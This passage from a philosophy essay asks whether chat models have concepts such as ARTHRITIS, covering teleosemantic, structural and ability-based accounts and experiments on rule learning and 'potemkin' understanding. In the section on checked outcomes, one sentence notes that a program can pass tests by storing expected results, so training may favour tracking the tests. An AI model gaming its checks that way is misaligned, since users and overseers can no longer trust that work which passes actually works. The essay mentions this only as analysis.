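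Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal procedure should determine whether a model has meaning, when pretraining gives the model most of its abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that meaning and impressive performance are separate. Many simple animals have states that are about things in the world, and a complex system could produce impressive output without any such states.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye claim that training rewards token prediction throughout. This fairly describes further training on example conversations. It fits preference training less well, because the score depends on the whole answer and no existing text determines which token should come next.

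*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, raises a more serious objection. It argues that later training directs a model's states towards human beliefs. If all the judges believe that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, training will favour answers that say so. A frog gets fed by catching a fly, whatever anyone believes about flies, but training rewards a true answer about arthritis only if the judges believe it.

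Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that careful judges are usually right, so tracking arthritis explains most of the model's success. But tracking what careful judges believe explains all of it, including the answers that won approval by repeating the judges' mistakes. I think the objection succeeds if opinions are the only feedback.

### Training on checked outcomes

Developers now also train models on tasks where a computer checks the result. Suppose a model has to write a program that averages each patient's pain scores. If a patient has no scores and the program doesn't handle this, it divides by zero and crashes, regardless of anyone's opinion of the code. Training on many such tasks favours states that track whether a list can be empty, because tracking this helps the model write programs that work. The case for saying these states have a worldly function is about as strong as it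 is for the frog's, though the part of the world they concern is a running program.

The argument is harder to extend to arthritis. A medical question in a training set normally comes with an answer that doctors wrote, so checking the model's answer against it still measures agreement with an opinion. Feedback would have to depend on the disease itself, for instance through a later test of fluid from the joint. Even with an automatic check, if a program can pass its tests by storing the expected results, training may favour states that track the tests rather than the problem the program should solve.

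Tools matter for this argument only if they are used in training. Connecting a finished model to a hospital database gives it new information, but its states keep the functions they already had. In a 2026 blog post with the same title as their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière make the same point about a language model that engineers attach to a robot body. They contrast it with newer robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training includes images, the robot's own movements and the tasks it has to complete. Some states in these models persist because they help the robot achieve the right result.

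The post also suggests that a model's states might refer to things for which people have no concept, because its training is so unlike anything in human life. For example, a state might have the function of tracking whatever in a case description earns a high score, which could overlap a great deal with arthritis without being the same thing.

### Søgaard's objection from copies

Søgaard distinguishes five positions on what language models mean:

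- They have only syntax, which is how John Searle saw computer programs.
- Their words and states have inferential meaning but do not refer.
- They also refer, because their internal organisation matches the world.
- They also refer, because they belong to chains of communication.
- Only chatbots that have learned from human feedback refer, a view he attributes to Butlin and to Coelho Mollo and Millière.

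He defends a sixth position, on which base models and chatbots alike have both kinds of meaning, and internal organisation and outside causes both help fix reference.

Søgaard objects to the view that only chatbots refer. Suppose that model A, which has had only pretraining, is already so good at conversation that further training leaves every weight unchanged. Call the result B. On this view, B's words refer and A's do not, although the two models are identical. If people then shared both models online and others made copies of the copies, whether a given copy's output refers to anything would depend on whether the file descends from A or B, which Søgaard finds absurd.

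Søgaard's argument requires only that the case be possible, though real training would rarely leave a model unchanged. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that even finetuning on a narrow subject leaves strong traces in a model's activations.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the conclusion he finds absurd. They discuss a model whose random starting weights happen to equal those of a fully trained chat model. The case resembles Donald Davidson's Swampman, a duplicate of a person created by lightning in a swamp. In their view, the accidental model's states refer to nothing, because no history makes some of its outputs successes and others failures. Even brief training would start to change that. If a model reached the same weights through pretraining alone, its states would refer only as far as pretraining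 can make them refer.

Teleosemanticists can make this easier to accept by pointing out that natural selection preserves traits as well as altering them. If training left B's weights unchanged because its answers were already accurate, B's states were tested and kept, unlike A's. A may have a similar history if a developer tried several base models and released A because it answered medical questions well. Søgaard remarks that developers select models for their capabilities. He also allows external causes to help fix reference, and anyone who does so must accept, as Putnam did with Twin Earth, that internally identical systems can refer to different things.

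The objection does show that this kind of reference has little practical use on its own. A and B would give a patient the same advice, so learning that only B's words refer to arthritis would be no reason to choose B over A.

### Reference through matching structure

On a structural theory A and B cannot differ in this way, because their states stand in the same relations to one another. A set of states matches a set of things if someone can pair them so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. For distances, the condition might be

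d(a, b) < d(a, c) if and only if D(f(a), f(b)) < D(f(a), f(c))

Here a, b and c are states, f pairs each state with a thing, d is the distance between two states, and D is the distance between two things. If the things are colours, D measures how different two colours look. The state for "turquoise" should then be closer to the state for "blue" than to the state for "orange".

Søgaard's main evidence is that separately trained systems organise their representations in similar ways. Like Piantadosi and Hill, he points to the alignment of two languages without example translations. He argues that models must have learned more than syntax and inferential relations, because such alignment would otherwise be impossible.

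I doubt the first step of this argument. English speakers infer "animal" from "dog", and German speakers infer "Tier" from "Hund". Two networks of inferences with the same shape would line up even if no word in either referred to anything.

Alignment with images is better evidence. *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (Eichholtz, 2023) describes Søgaard's proposal to match a language model's representations of words with a vision model's representations of objects. Søgaard reports that simple linear mappings between the two work well. A vision model learns how to arrange its representations from pictures of dogs rather than sentences about them, so a shared network of inferences between words can't explain the match so easily.

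Søgaard uses "weak reference" for a link between words and some representation of the world, such as images or recordings of brain activity, and "strong reference" for a link between words and the world itself. He claims only that the evidence supports weak reference, and adds that people have no direct access to things either. But Burge's patient was wrong because of the state of his thigh, regardless of what any picture of it showed. A model with only weak reference would have a state that matches how images of joints are organised, which is less than a concept of arthritis.

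### Newman's objection and the colour wheel

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that structure is very easy to match. For example, four states might form a row, each linked to the next. We can give the Moon, a teapot, Belgium and a shoe the same structure by defining a relation that holds only between the Moon and the teapot, the teapot and Belgium, and Belgium and the shoe. We can do this with any four things, so the claim that the states match some structure in the world implies only that the world contains at least four things.

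Søgaard replies that nobody is free to invent the relations. On the model's side, the measure of similarity between two lists of numbers u and v is fixed as

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

He counts only relations in the world that people can recognise, such as distance in time or being a kind of something. This excludes the teapot, but it doesn't always leave a single match.

A painter's colour wheel has twelve evenly spaced hues, arranged like the numbers on a clock, with red at twelve, yellow at four and blue at eight. Turning the wheel by four hours moves red to yellow's position, yellow to blue's and blue to red's, but keeps every distance between hues the same. Twelve states with the same circular arrangement would therefore match the hues equally well before and after the turn, so their relations to one another could not determine whether one of them refers to red or to yellow.

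An experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, which Goldstein and Levinstein describe, illustrates the difficulty with directions. The researchers gave GPT-3 small grids of zeros containing a single 1, with a few examples of how to describe where the 1 was. GPT-3 could then describe new grids, even when the researchers rotated the grids so that the answers no longer fitted the ordinary meanings of "left" and "right". Which directions the words picked out therefore depended on the examples as well as the model's internal arrangement.

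Real colours are less symmetrical than the wheel. Pure yellow is much lighter than pure blue. Colour words are also connected to other words, and if "red" referred to yellow, its connection to "blood" would be hard to explain. These irregularities rule out most rotations. But Williams calls the match researchers found between language models and human colour space modest, so a slightly wrong pairing might fit almost as well as the right one.

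Williams raises another problem, which irregularities do not solve. People use "turquoise" in much the same contexts as "blue", so the statistics of colour words have a similar structure to the colours themselves, and a model that matches one will match the other. To refer to colours, the model must succeed because it matches the colours. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the asteroids would have nothing to do with whether the frog catches flies.

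Some relations among a model's states do affect its answers. Williams describes an experiment in which researchers extracted the change that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" inside a model and added it while the model was processing the names of other countries. The model then often gave "Beijing" for "China" and "Mogadishu" for "Somalia", or at least became more likely to give the right capital, though the change had no effect in 37% of cases. The model evidently used the relation, but the experiment doesn't show whether the relation matched countries and their capitals or sentences about them.

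Søgaard cites studies in which models performed better the more closely their structure matched that of other languages or of databases of facts. But if the tasks consist of producing the right text, a match with the structure of text might explain their success equally well. Structural theorists therefore need to say what the model's task is, and Butlin disagrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about this.

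### Evidence for function and for structure

Researchers would have to study a chat model's training as well as the finished model to show that it has a state with the function of tracking arthritis. The best evidence would come from cases in which what people write about the disease doesn't match the disease itself. Developers could train the model on patients whose doctors first wrote "sprain" but whose joint fluid later showed arthritis, and score its answers by the laboratory result. If a state came to follow the laboratory results more closely than the doctors' first notes, and training strengthened it because it did so, there would be good reason to think the state is about the disease. Researchers could then test whether the model's wrong diagnoses come from that state misrepresenting the patient.

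The structural view requires evidence that the model exploits relations among diseases. People often mention osteoarthritis and osteoporosis together and sometimes confuse them, although osteoarthritis affects the joints and osteoporosis weakens the bones. The model should distinguish them when it recommends a treatment, and distorting the relation between its internal states for the two diseases should make its advice worse. Researchers should also build a rival arrangement from word counts alone. If it predicted the model's successes and mistakes just as well, researchers would have no reason to think that the match between the model's states and the diseases explained those results.

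## Having a concept as having an ability

On ability-based accounts, having a concept consists in being able to do certain things. A doctor who has the concept ARTHRITIS, for example, can tell an arthritic knee from a sprained one. She can recognise that the "bad hands" a patient complains about and the "osteoarthritis" in an old referral letter are the same condition. She can also wonder whether the patient's dog has arthritis, even if she has never had that thought before.

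The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) counts Michael Dummett and Anthony Kenny among the philosophers who treat having a concept as having an ability. Dummett pointed out that a person can understand a second language by translating it into her first. If she understood her first language by translating it into a mental language, something would still have to explain how she understands the mental words. Dummett thought philosophers might as well explain the significance of the first language directly. Critics answer that abilities need explaining too, and that internal representations usually explain them best. One advantage of an ability-based account for researchers who study chat models is that they can test many abilities without first settling what an internal state refers to.

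### Sorting and re-identifying

Psychologists most often test whether someone can sort the things a concept applies to from the things it doesn't. In *Having Concepts*, Fodor points out that nobody can do this for every case. Some dogs died long ago and left no trace, and others might look so much like cats that no one could tell the difference. At most, then, having the concept DOG could require sorting good instances under favourable conditions.

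Being able to sort things doesn't seem to be enough to have a concept, either. English speakers effortlessly hear the difference between /r/ and /l/. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they could do so without any representation of /r/ that they can use in deliberate thought. Similarly, a spam filter sorts email very well but cannot think about whether spam is getting more common.

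Millikan (2021), in *Knowing What I'm Thinking Of*, focuses on the ability to recognise that two of one's thoughts are about the same thing. Suppose a woman sees somebody walking up the street and takes her to be her friend Alice. The next day she hears that the mayor is in Washington. Because she knows that Alice is the mayor, she concludes that Alice is in Washington. Without this ability, what she learned by sight, by name and by description would remain three separate pieces of information. A chat model needs the same ability to connect "RA" in a patient's notes with "the trouble in her hands" in a message from the patient's daughter.

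Millikan regards this ability as know-how, which is more than a disposition. Everybody is disposed to trip in some circumstances, but tripping takes no know-how. Know-how serves a purpose, so it can fail, as when someone mistakes a stranger up the street for a person they know. Millikan explains such purposes by biological design, which includes mechanisms that experience is supposed to tune. Anyone who applies her view to a language model has to find the purposes in its training instead, and it is disputed what training selects for.

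### Recombining

Evans's generality constraint requires a thinker's concepts to combine freely with one another. In its simplest form it says:

if S can think Fa and S can think Gb, then S can think Ga and S can think Fb

If a thinker can think that Ravi has arthritis and that Ann plays the violin, they can also think that Ravi plays the violin and that Ann has arthritis. A thinker who can think of m objects and n properties can therefore think m × n thoughts that attribute one of those properties to one of those objects. With twenty people and thirty properties, the thinker needs only fifty concepts to think 600 such thoughts.

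Evans limited the constraint to combinations that make sense, so a thinker need not be able to think that Tuesday has arthritis. *The Generality of Particular Thought* argues that the strong version is still too strong, and defends a weaker one. Evans also held that the thinker must know what it would be for Ann to have arthritis, which is more than the formula suggests. Millikan takes him to mean that the thinker can use the concept in further judgments for which she has grounds.

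This extra requirement matters for language models, because a program that fills in the blanks of "___ has ___" can print all 600 sentences. A tester should ask what follows from an unfamiliar combination. For example, if Ann's arthritis is worst in her left hand, a model that can combine ARTHRITIS with VIOLINIST should predict that she will have more trouble pressing the strings than holding the bow.

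The philosopher Elisabeth Camp distinguishes between combining representations when a stimulus prompts it and being able to combine and use them independently of such a stimulus. A monkey might think LEOPARD IN TREE when it sees a leopard in a tree and SNAKE IN GRASS when it sees a snake in the grass. If it saw a snake in a tree, it would think SNAKE IN TREE. Its representations recombine, but it can't consider where a leopard might be tonight before it chooses a place to sleep. Camp thinks that conceptual thought also requires the ability to combine representations without being prompted by a stimulus. Shea (2022), in *Concepts as Plug & Play Devices*, similarly complains that most research on concepts concerns how people categorise something in front of them, when people also use concepts to work out what to do with no stimulus present.

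The stimulus that matters to Camp is the situation a thought is about, so a chat model isn't in the monkey's position just because each of its answers starts with a prompt. If you ask a friend what she would do in a fire, she thinks about fires even though none is present. A text-only model is never in the presence of arthritis, so its use of the concept is independent of the disease by default, but it may still depend on the word "arthritis". To check, a tester could ask the model to suggest a present for a keen cook whose knuckles are stiff and swollen every morning, and see whether it rules out a hand-cranked pepper mill.

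### Triangles and trilaterals

Fodor argues that having a concept can't consist in an ability to sort things. Suppose that all dogs bark and nothing else does. Someone with the concept BARKER but not the concept DOG could then sort dogs perfectly. An ability theorist can distinguish the two concepts by asking how this person would sort a dog that had lost its bark. But that method doesn't work for TRIANGLE and TRILATERAL (a closed figure with three straight sides), because all possible triangles are trilaterals and vice versa. Sorting by either concept would give the same results even in imaginary cases. They are still different concepts, since one concerns angles and the other sides, and someone could have either without the other.

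An obvious fix is to require that people sort triangles *as triangles*. Fodor objects that this is circular. Only someone who already has the concept TRIANGLE can sort them that way, so the ability presupposes the concept it was supposed to explain.

Chrisley's *Individuating Concepts* responds to an earlier version of the argument. He accepts that an ability theorist has to find some difference between the two kinds of sorting, but thinks it could lie, for example, in what people say. Fodor's own remark about favourable conditions suggests another difference, which is that the two abilities need different conditions even though they pick out the same figures. If someone lays coins over the corners of a triangle, a person who counts sides can carry on as before, while a person who counts corners has to work out what is under the coins.

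The ability theorist can answer the charge of circularity by describing how the sorting works without mentioning TRIANGLE. One procedure is to follow the edge of the figure, count the places where it changes direction, and accept the figure if there are three. A machine could run this procedure without already having TRIANGLE. Fodor could then ask what it takes to have CHANGE OF DIRECTION and THREE, so the explanation has to end in abilities that need no concepts. Such an explanation is plausible for TRIANGLE, but nobody has come close to giving one for ARTHRITIS. Chrisley also suggests a less ambitious position, on which the account need not reduce concepts to anything simpler. An account of how sorting, re-identifying and recombining fit together can be informative even if it uses the word "concept".

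Fodor also argues that sorting abilities do not combine the way concepts do. His example is an invented species, the night-flying bluebird. Blue things are easiest to recognise in daylight and night-fliers at night, so a person could be good at recognising both but very bad at recognising night-flying bluebirds. Yet anyone who has the concepts BLUEBIRD and NIGHT-FLYING can think about night-flying bluebirds. This is a good objection to the claim that having a concept is just being able to recognise its instances. The objection is weaker if the ability includes knowing how to find out whether something is an instance, since someone with both concepts could catch a bird at night and check its feathers in daylight.

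Fodor's own proposal is that having DOG is being able to think about dogs as such. Thinking of dogs only as Granny's favourite animals doesn't count. McGinn, in *Fodor on Concept Possession*, replies that this still treats having a concept as an ability, and that concepts are not abilities at all. A paralysed person has legs but cannot walk, so having legs is not the ability to walk. Similarly, if developers trained a chat model to refuse every medical question, it would be hasty to conclude that they had removed ARTHRITIS from it. The ability theorist can say that the model keeps the ability but never exercises it, but presumably that is true because of something that remains inside the model.

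Prinz and Clark, in *Putting Concepts to Work*, make the opposite complaint, that Fodor's account allows for a pure thinker that never does anything. They argue that evolved creatures are nothing like that, because their brains exist to guide action. Evolution didn't produce language models, so this argument doesn't show that a model can't be a pure thinker, but it does give a reason to ask what a model can do with its concepts besides write.

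### Lavender by the front door

Shea (2024) identifies concepts with representations rather than abilities, but he also explains much of what concepts do. In *Concepts at the Interface*, he asks readers to picture a skiing crab in a graduation gown. Most readers will never have had that thought before, but they can say which way the crab is moving and whether the gown is flapping. They form the thought by recombining concepts, and they get the details from special-purpose systems for simulating situations. People can reason in sentence-like steps about any subject, while these systems hold much richer information about a few. Shea thinks human thought is powerful because the same concept can be used in both reasoning and simulation.

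In the commentary *Distinctively Human*, Fisher applies this to language models. A person deciding whether to plant lavender by the front door might picture it there, imagine hearing the bees on the way out each morning, and remember that lavender likes to face south. ChatGPT gives a helpful list of considerations when asked the same question. But a text model can't see, smell or pick lavender, so in Fisher's view it can't simulate doing so. It also doesn't seem to have a long-term memory of facts about lavender, since it works out each answer afresh from the statistics of text. Fisher concludes that such models lack "plug-and-playability", but leaves open whether they can reason abstractly.

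The point about memory is the weaker of the two. A trained model's weights store a great deal, and models seem able to draw on a stored relation, since researchers extracted a change that led from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and reused it for other countries. The point about the senses holds for a text-only model, though its bearing on concepts is less clear. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes patients who have lost the motor abilities that usually go with a concept such as HAMMER but can still name a picture of a hammer and say what it is for. If those patients still have HAMMER, a concept can survive the loss of at least one of its usual connections.

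Shea replies that even a text model might have something like a special-purpose system. If it has learned which colours resemble which, it may be able to use that arrangement to run a simple simulation of how colours look. He doesn't claim this would be enough, because nobody has settled what makes a computation a sensory simulation. He also allows that human thought might get its flexibility from some clever set of special-purpose combinations, in which case free recombination would not be a property of human concepts either.

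Many current models also take in images, use software tools or control robots, so Fisher's premise no longer fully applies to them. Images give a model a new way to sort things. However, the models that kept most of their accuracy on medical questions after researchers withheld the images suggest that a model may receive an image and hardly use it. Taking in images would also not satisfy Shea's account, which requires a model to go from a concept to a simulation. A model that uses a design program to draw a plan of the garden, checks where the shadows fall and moves the lavender does something like this, although the simulation runs outside the model.

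Robots offer the most direct test. Shea allows that a language model connected to a robot controller might count as using sensorimotor knowledge, and thinks the critical step may be combining different kinds of representation into one picture of a situation. Suppose a household robot hears that its owner's arthritis is bad today. If it then loosens the lid of the jam jar before putting the jar on the table, without any instruction about lids, it has connected ARTHRITIS to how hard things are to grip. A robot that can unscrew lids and recite facts about arthritis may not connect the two abilities.

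### From descriptions to concepts

Researchers have tested some of these abilities directly. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a model a reverse dictionary task, in which it had to produce the word that matched a description. "Earth's natural satellite" and "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" should both lead to "moon", so success requires something like Millikan's re-identification. Before each question, the model saw between one and 120 example descriptions paired with words, all for other things.

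LLaMA3-70B, an open model from 2024, gave exactly the right word 79.5% of the time after one example and 89.5% after 24. Further examples made little difference. Results were similar for different descriptions of the same thing, and for abstract concepts as well as objects. Scrambling a description's word order made the model's answers worse, so it was not relying only on which words appeared. Another 66 open models showed similar trends, and larger ones generally did better.

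Xu and colleagues then tried to mislead the model by showing it the description they were about to ask about, paired with a random letter or word. When this was the only example, the model copied the wrong label. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it gradually switched to the proper word, evidently because it had worked out from those examples what kind of answer to give. It isn't clear that the model should have ignored the label, since a person might reasonably take the odd pairing as a new code word.

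They also compared the model's activations with people's judgments. In one task, people had chosen the odd one out from pictures of three objects. Although the model had never seen the pictures, distances between its activations for the three concepts predicted the choice 52.4% of the time, compared with a third for guessing and 43.5% for an older method of representing words.

All this is good evidence that a model can reach the same concept by different routes, but weaker evidence of recombination. Definitions of "moon" are common in training text, and the experiment with false labels doesn't rule out that the model memorized some of these definitions. Descriptions of things invented for the test would be stronger evidence of recombination.

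### Learning what "wudsy" means

To avoid familiar definitions, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, adapted a game in which people learn an invented word. A player sees a few objects of different sizes, colours and shapes, guesses which of them are "wudsy", learns the right answers and moves on to the next group. The rule might be "blue or small, but not both", or it might depend on the rest of the group, as in "the only blue object". The game had 112 rules, with about 75 objects for each. Loo and colleagues described the objects in words to ten language models and compared the models with people who had played the original game, about 22 for each rule.

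The scores cover the last quarter of the objects, by which time a player should have worked out the rule. On the 34 rules that need only words like "and", "or" and "not", GPT-4 labelled 98.7% of objects correctly, and people averaged 93.2%. On the other 78, which need ideas such as "every" or "some", GPT-4 got 73.7%, a much smaller model, Gemma-7B, got 78.4%, and people got 79.2%.

The rules that GPT-4 gave when asked show how little a good score can reveal about the concept behind it. One rule was "the unique object that is a blue circle". GPT-4 proposed "small blue circle", which fitted 98% of the labels it had seen and leaves out uniqueness altogether. This is Fodor's BARKER in practice. In the harder set it never stated the correct rule by the end, and instead strung together descriptions of objects that had been wudsy so far. (Its stated rules did usually agree with its own labels, and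 how far models define and apply a concept in the same way is a question of its own.)

An experiment by Loo and colleagues comes closer to Evans's constraint. They trained Gemma-7B to predict people's answers, including mistakes, on 92 of the 112 rules and tested it on the other 20. It did about as well on those 20 as a version trained on all 112. The new rules shared parts with the old ones. For example, a model that has practised "circle or blue but not both" already has most of what it needs for "circle or not blue but not both". The training made almost no difference on two further rules about which colour was in the majority or minority in a group, an idea that none of the 112 rules used. This is roughly what we would expect from the generality constraint, which covers only new combinations of concepts a thinker already has.

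Loo and colleagues contrast this with earlier findings, including those of Kim and Linzen in 2020, that language models generalise poorly to new combinations. In 2023 Lake and Baroni greatly improved this kind of generalisation by building recombination into a network's training. Gemma had no such training before the experiment, though it had been trained on an enormous amount of text.

These models are now old, so GPT-4's trouble with "every" and "some" doesn't show what the leading models of late 2026 can do. The game also has exact rules about a handful of sizes, colours and shapes, so a model that plays it perfectly may not handle ARTHRITIS or DECEPTION as well.

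### How reliable, and with how much help

An ability need not work every time. Fodor notes that someone can grasp modus ponens and still fail to recognise an instance with a premise five hundred thousand words long. Millikan adds that an ability may work properly only in unusual conditions, so it can fail often and still be intact. So no success rate separates having the concept ARTHRITIS from lacking it. A tester has to say which conditions count as favourable and why failures outside them don't matter.

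For language models, the wording of the prompt is one of those conditions. Ellis reported in 2024 that GPT-4 did far worse than people at the wudsy game with the same objects. Loo and colleagues found that it did about as well as people, and suspect that the difference is due to a different prompt or an update to GPT-4. The prompt also seems to have mattered in the reverse dictionary. The extra examples described other things, so they couldn't have taught LLaMA what a moon is, and they probably made the task clearer instead.

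Researchers can fairly give a model clear instructions, as they would a person. But if they try fifty prompts and report the best one, they have shown only that some wording produces the right answers, and the wording itself may be part of the reason the model succeeds. They can guard against this by choosing the prompt on one set of cases and testing it on another.

Tool use calls for a similar judgment. Nobody thinks people lack the concept DIVISION just because they do long division on paper. But a child who copies a division problem into a calculator may well lack it if she can't say when dividing would be useful. Likewise, a model that forwards every X-ray to a diagnostic program and repeats the diagnosis is relying on the program's ability to sort cases. If the model asks for the X-ray because the pattern of stiffness suggests arthritis, and questions a diagnosis that doesn't fit the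 patient's age, it is itself using the concept ARTHRITIS.

Written reasoning has a better claim than a diagnostic program to count as part of a model's own ability, because the model produces every step. It doesn't always help. When Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state its rule before labelling the objects, its accuracy fell from 98.7% to 93.4% on the simpler rules and from 73.7% to 68.7% on the others. The result probably wouldn't hold for newer models trained to reason at length, but it shows that an ability can exist without the explicit reasoning that people expect to find behind it. It therefore makes sense to test a model alone, with written reasoning and with tools, and to credit each ability to the system that has it. Somebody who uses a chat model with a diagnostic program attached cares mostly about what the two can do together, but the model's own ability matters when the program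 is unavailable.

### Testing for ARTHRITIS

On an ability-based account, to have the concept of arthritis, the chat model would have to distinguish arthritis from similar conditions, such as bursitis and sprains, whether patients or textbooks describe them. It would also have to follow one patient through a long record in which the disease appears as an abbreviation, a nickname and a shadow on an X-ray, without confusing her with another patient who has the same surname.

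For recombination, researchers could take twenty medical conditions and twenty kinds of patient, from violinists to racehorses, and draw pairs at random from the 400 combinations. Each question should turn on a consequence of the pairing. Suppose the model answers 95% of questions about arthritis correctly, and 95% of questions about violinists. If its mistakes on the two subjects are independent and combining them adds no difficulty, it should get about

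0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90

of the combined questions right. A score near 90% would suggest that the model recombines the concepts freely, and a score of 60% that it knows about arthritis mainly in the company it usually keeps.

Some of the questions should leave the disease unnamed, like the request for a cook's present, to test whether the model uses ARTHRITIS without being prompted to. For Shea's richer notion of a concept, researchers would also have to show that the model can use images or movements to work out something that isn't in its text. For example, it might use a photograph of a medicine bottle's cap to work out whether a patient with stiff fingers could open the bottle.

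## Consistency as evidence: defining, applying and checking

Language models often define a concept correctly but fail to apply it, whereas a patient who hears a doctor define arthritis correctly will usually assume that the doctor can also recognise a case of it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, clearly and correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that did not rhyme, though it correctly said so when asked about them. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that exams written for people are poor tests of whether a model understands a concept.

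### Keystones and potemkins

Mancoridis and colleagues start from a thin notion of a concept, as a set of rules for describing objects. The concept HAIKU, for instance, sorts poems into haikus and others. They let X be all the pieces of text that are relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is then a function

f: X → {0, 1}

that gives 1 to the texts it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. Exactly one interpretation, f\*, is correct.

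Nobody can compare f with f\* on every text. Exams still work for people, on this theory, because people misunderstand concepts in few and predictable ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake. Let Fₕ be the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts such that

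if f ∈ Fₕ and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who gets every keystone right must therefore have the right interpretation. A language model might have an interpretation that no person would have, one that agrees with f\* on every keystone but differs from it elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. A potemkin is any text that such a model misinterprets.

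"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" concludes that keystones are valid tests for models if models can interpret a concept in the same set of ways as people. A weaker condition would be enough, that people could share any interpretation a model might have, because a model need not be capable of every human mistake. But the way developers train models doesn't guarantee even this weaker condition.

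### From definitions to examples

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts: twelve literary techniques such as slant rhyme, nine ideas from game theory such as Pareto optimality, and eleven psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time.

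Each time the model defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could use the concept. It had to classify examples, generate an example that met extra conditions, and edit a text so that the concept applied to it or no longer did. The reported failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing.

The first of these is not a plain error rate. Someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the errors on that task to make a score of 1 mean no better than guessing:

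2 × 0.275 = 0.55

The models therefore misclassified 27.5% of the examples. The other two rates are not doubled, so the models failed about 40% of those tasks. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, says that doubling makes the results harder to interpret, but it then wrongly halves the other two rates as well. In the detailed results, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a failure rate of 1.00 with a standard error of zero when generating examples from game theory, which makes sense only if every example failed.

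### Whether people would do better

These failures are evidence of potemkins only if people who gave the same definitions would have passed the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they did not test people on the tasks. The LessWrong post objects that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply. If that is common, a definition is not a keystone even for people.

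Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They simulated larger keystone sets, which required some correct classifications as well as the definition, and found that models that passed did only modestly better afterwards. However, they counted a model as understanding a concept if it then answered ten more questions. If that means getting all ten right, a model that is right 90% of the time would pass only about a third of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

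Some of the tasks also required much more than a grasp of the concept. A model might have to construct a three-by-three table of payoffs with a set number of Pareto optimal outcomes and no repeated numbers, or write an analogy about friendship that used dialogue and included the word "gravity". A model could fail by losing track of one of these conditions. Testing the same models without the extra conditions would help to show whether they lacked the competence or had it but performed poorly.

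The answers for psychological biases are open to dispute. Mancoridis and colleagues took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists voted on whether each writer showed a given bias. In one post, a 19-year-old worries because his girlfriend is secretive and keeps her phone away from him. The psychologists had to decide whether this was naive cynicism, the assumption that other people's motives are more selfish than one's own, and competent judges could easily disagree. Six of the seven models had their highest classification error rates on the biases. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 41% of the bias examples but only 9% of those from game theory, where a calculation can usually settle the answer.

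The benchmark is therefore good evidence that these models could define concepts they did not apply reliably, but much weaker evidence that they misunderstood those concepts in ways no person would.

### Models that reject their own examples

Disputed labels matter less when a model judges its own examples. Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five instances and five non-instances of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each example to the model that had written it and asked whether it was an instance. The score was twice the rate of disagreement, as it was for classification. The average score was 0.22, so models disagreed with themselves on 11% of the examples. GPT-4o scored 0.64, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 0.03.

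This result is hard to fit into the framework of interpretations. If a model offers x as an example, implying f(x) = 1, and later rejects it, implying f(x) = 0, no single function describes its answers. Potemkin understanding is defined as having one wrong interpretation, but GPT-4o's answers suggest that it sometimes had no stable interpretation.

Disagreement between what a model writes and how it later judges that writing can also be evidence that it has the concept. A poet who writes a line of eight syllables, counts them and crosses the line out has not shown that she lacks the concept HAIKU. Similarly, GPT-4o was correct when it denied that its own words rhymed. Defending the rhyme would have made it more consistent, but wrong. Before concluding that a model lacks a concept, a tester needs to find out whether the writing or the checking failed.

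### What the "lower bound" bounds

Mancoridis and colleagues also devised an automatic test that works for any subject. They began with questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Whenever a model answered one correctly, they had it write five related questions, answer them, and add a subtle error to a copy of each answer. The model then graded both versions, and a grade counted as a failure if it differed from the expected one. On average, about 31% of the grades were failures, which gives a score of 0.62 when doubled as before.

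In one example, Claude correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly called them third cousins, but marked this answer wrong when grading it.

The researchers describe the score as a lower bound on the potemkin rate, because a model that approved its own wrong answer would show a further misunderstanding that the test would not detect. But an unexpected grade shows only that something went wrong in answering, altering or grading. The model might have made an arithmetic slip, or the grader might have been strict, since its instructions were to accept an answer only if all the reasoning was completely correct. If the model failed to add an error and then rightly approved the unaltered answer, that also counted against it. The test therefore gives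 a lower bound on mistakes somewhere in the procedure, and the figure for that bound is 31%, not 62%.

The two automatic tests also rank the models very differently. On the doubled scales, where lower is better, o3-mini scored 0.03 for rejecting its own examples and 0.66 on the exam-based test, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61 and 0.36. If both tests measured how firmly a model held its concepts, they should rank these two models similarly.

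### Twelve tests of self-consistency

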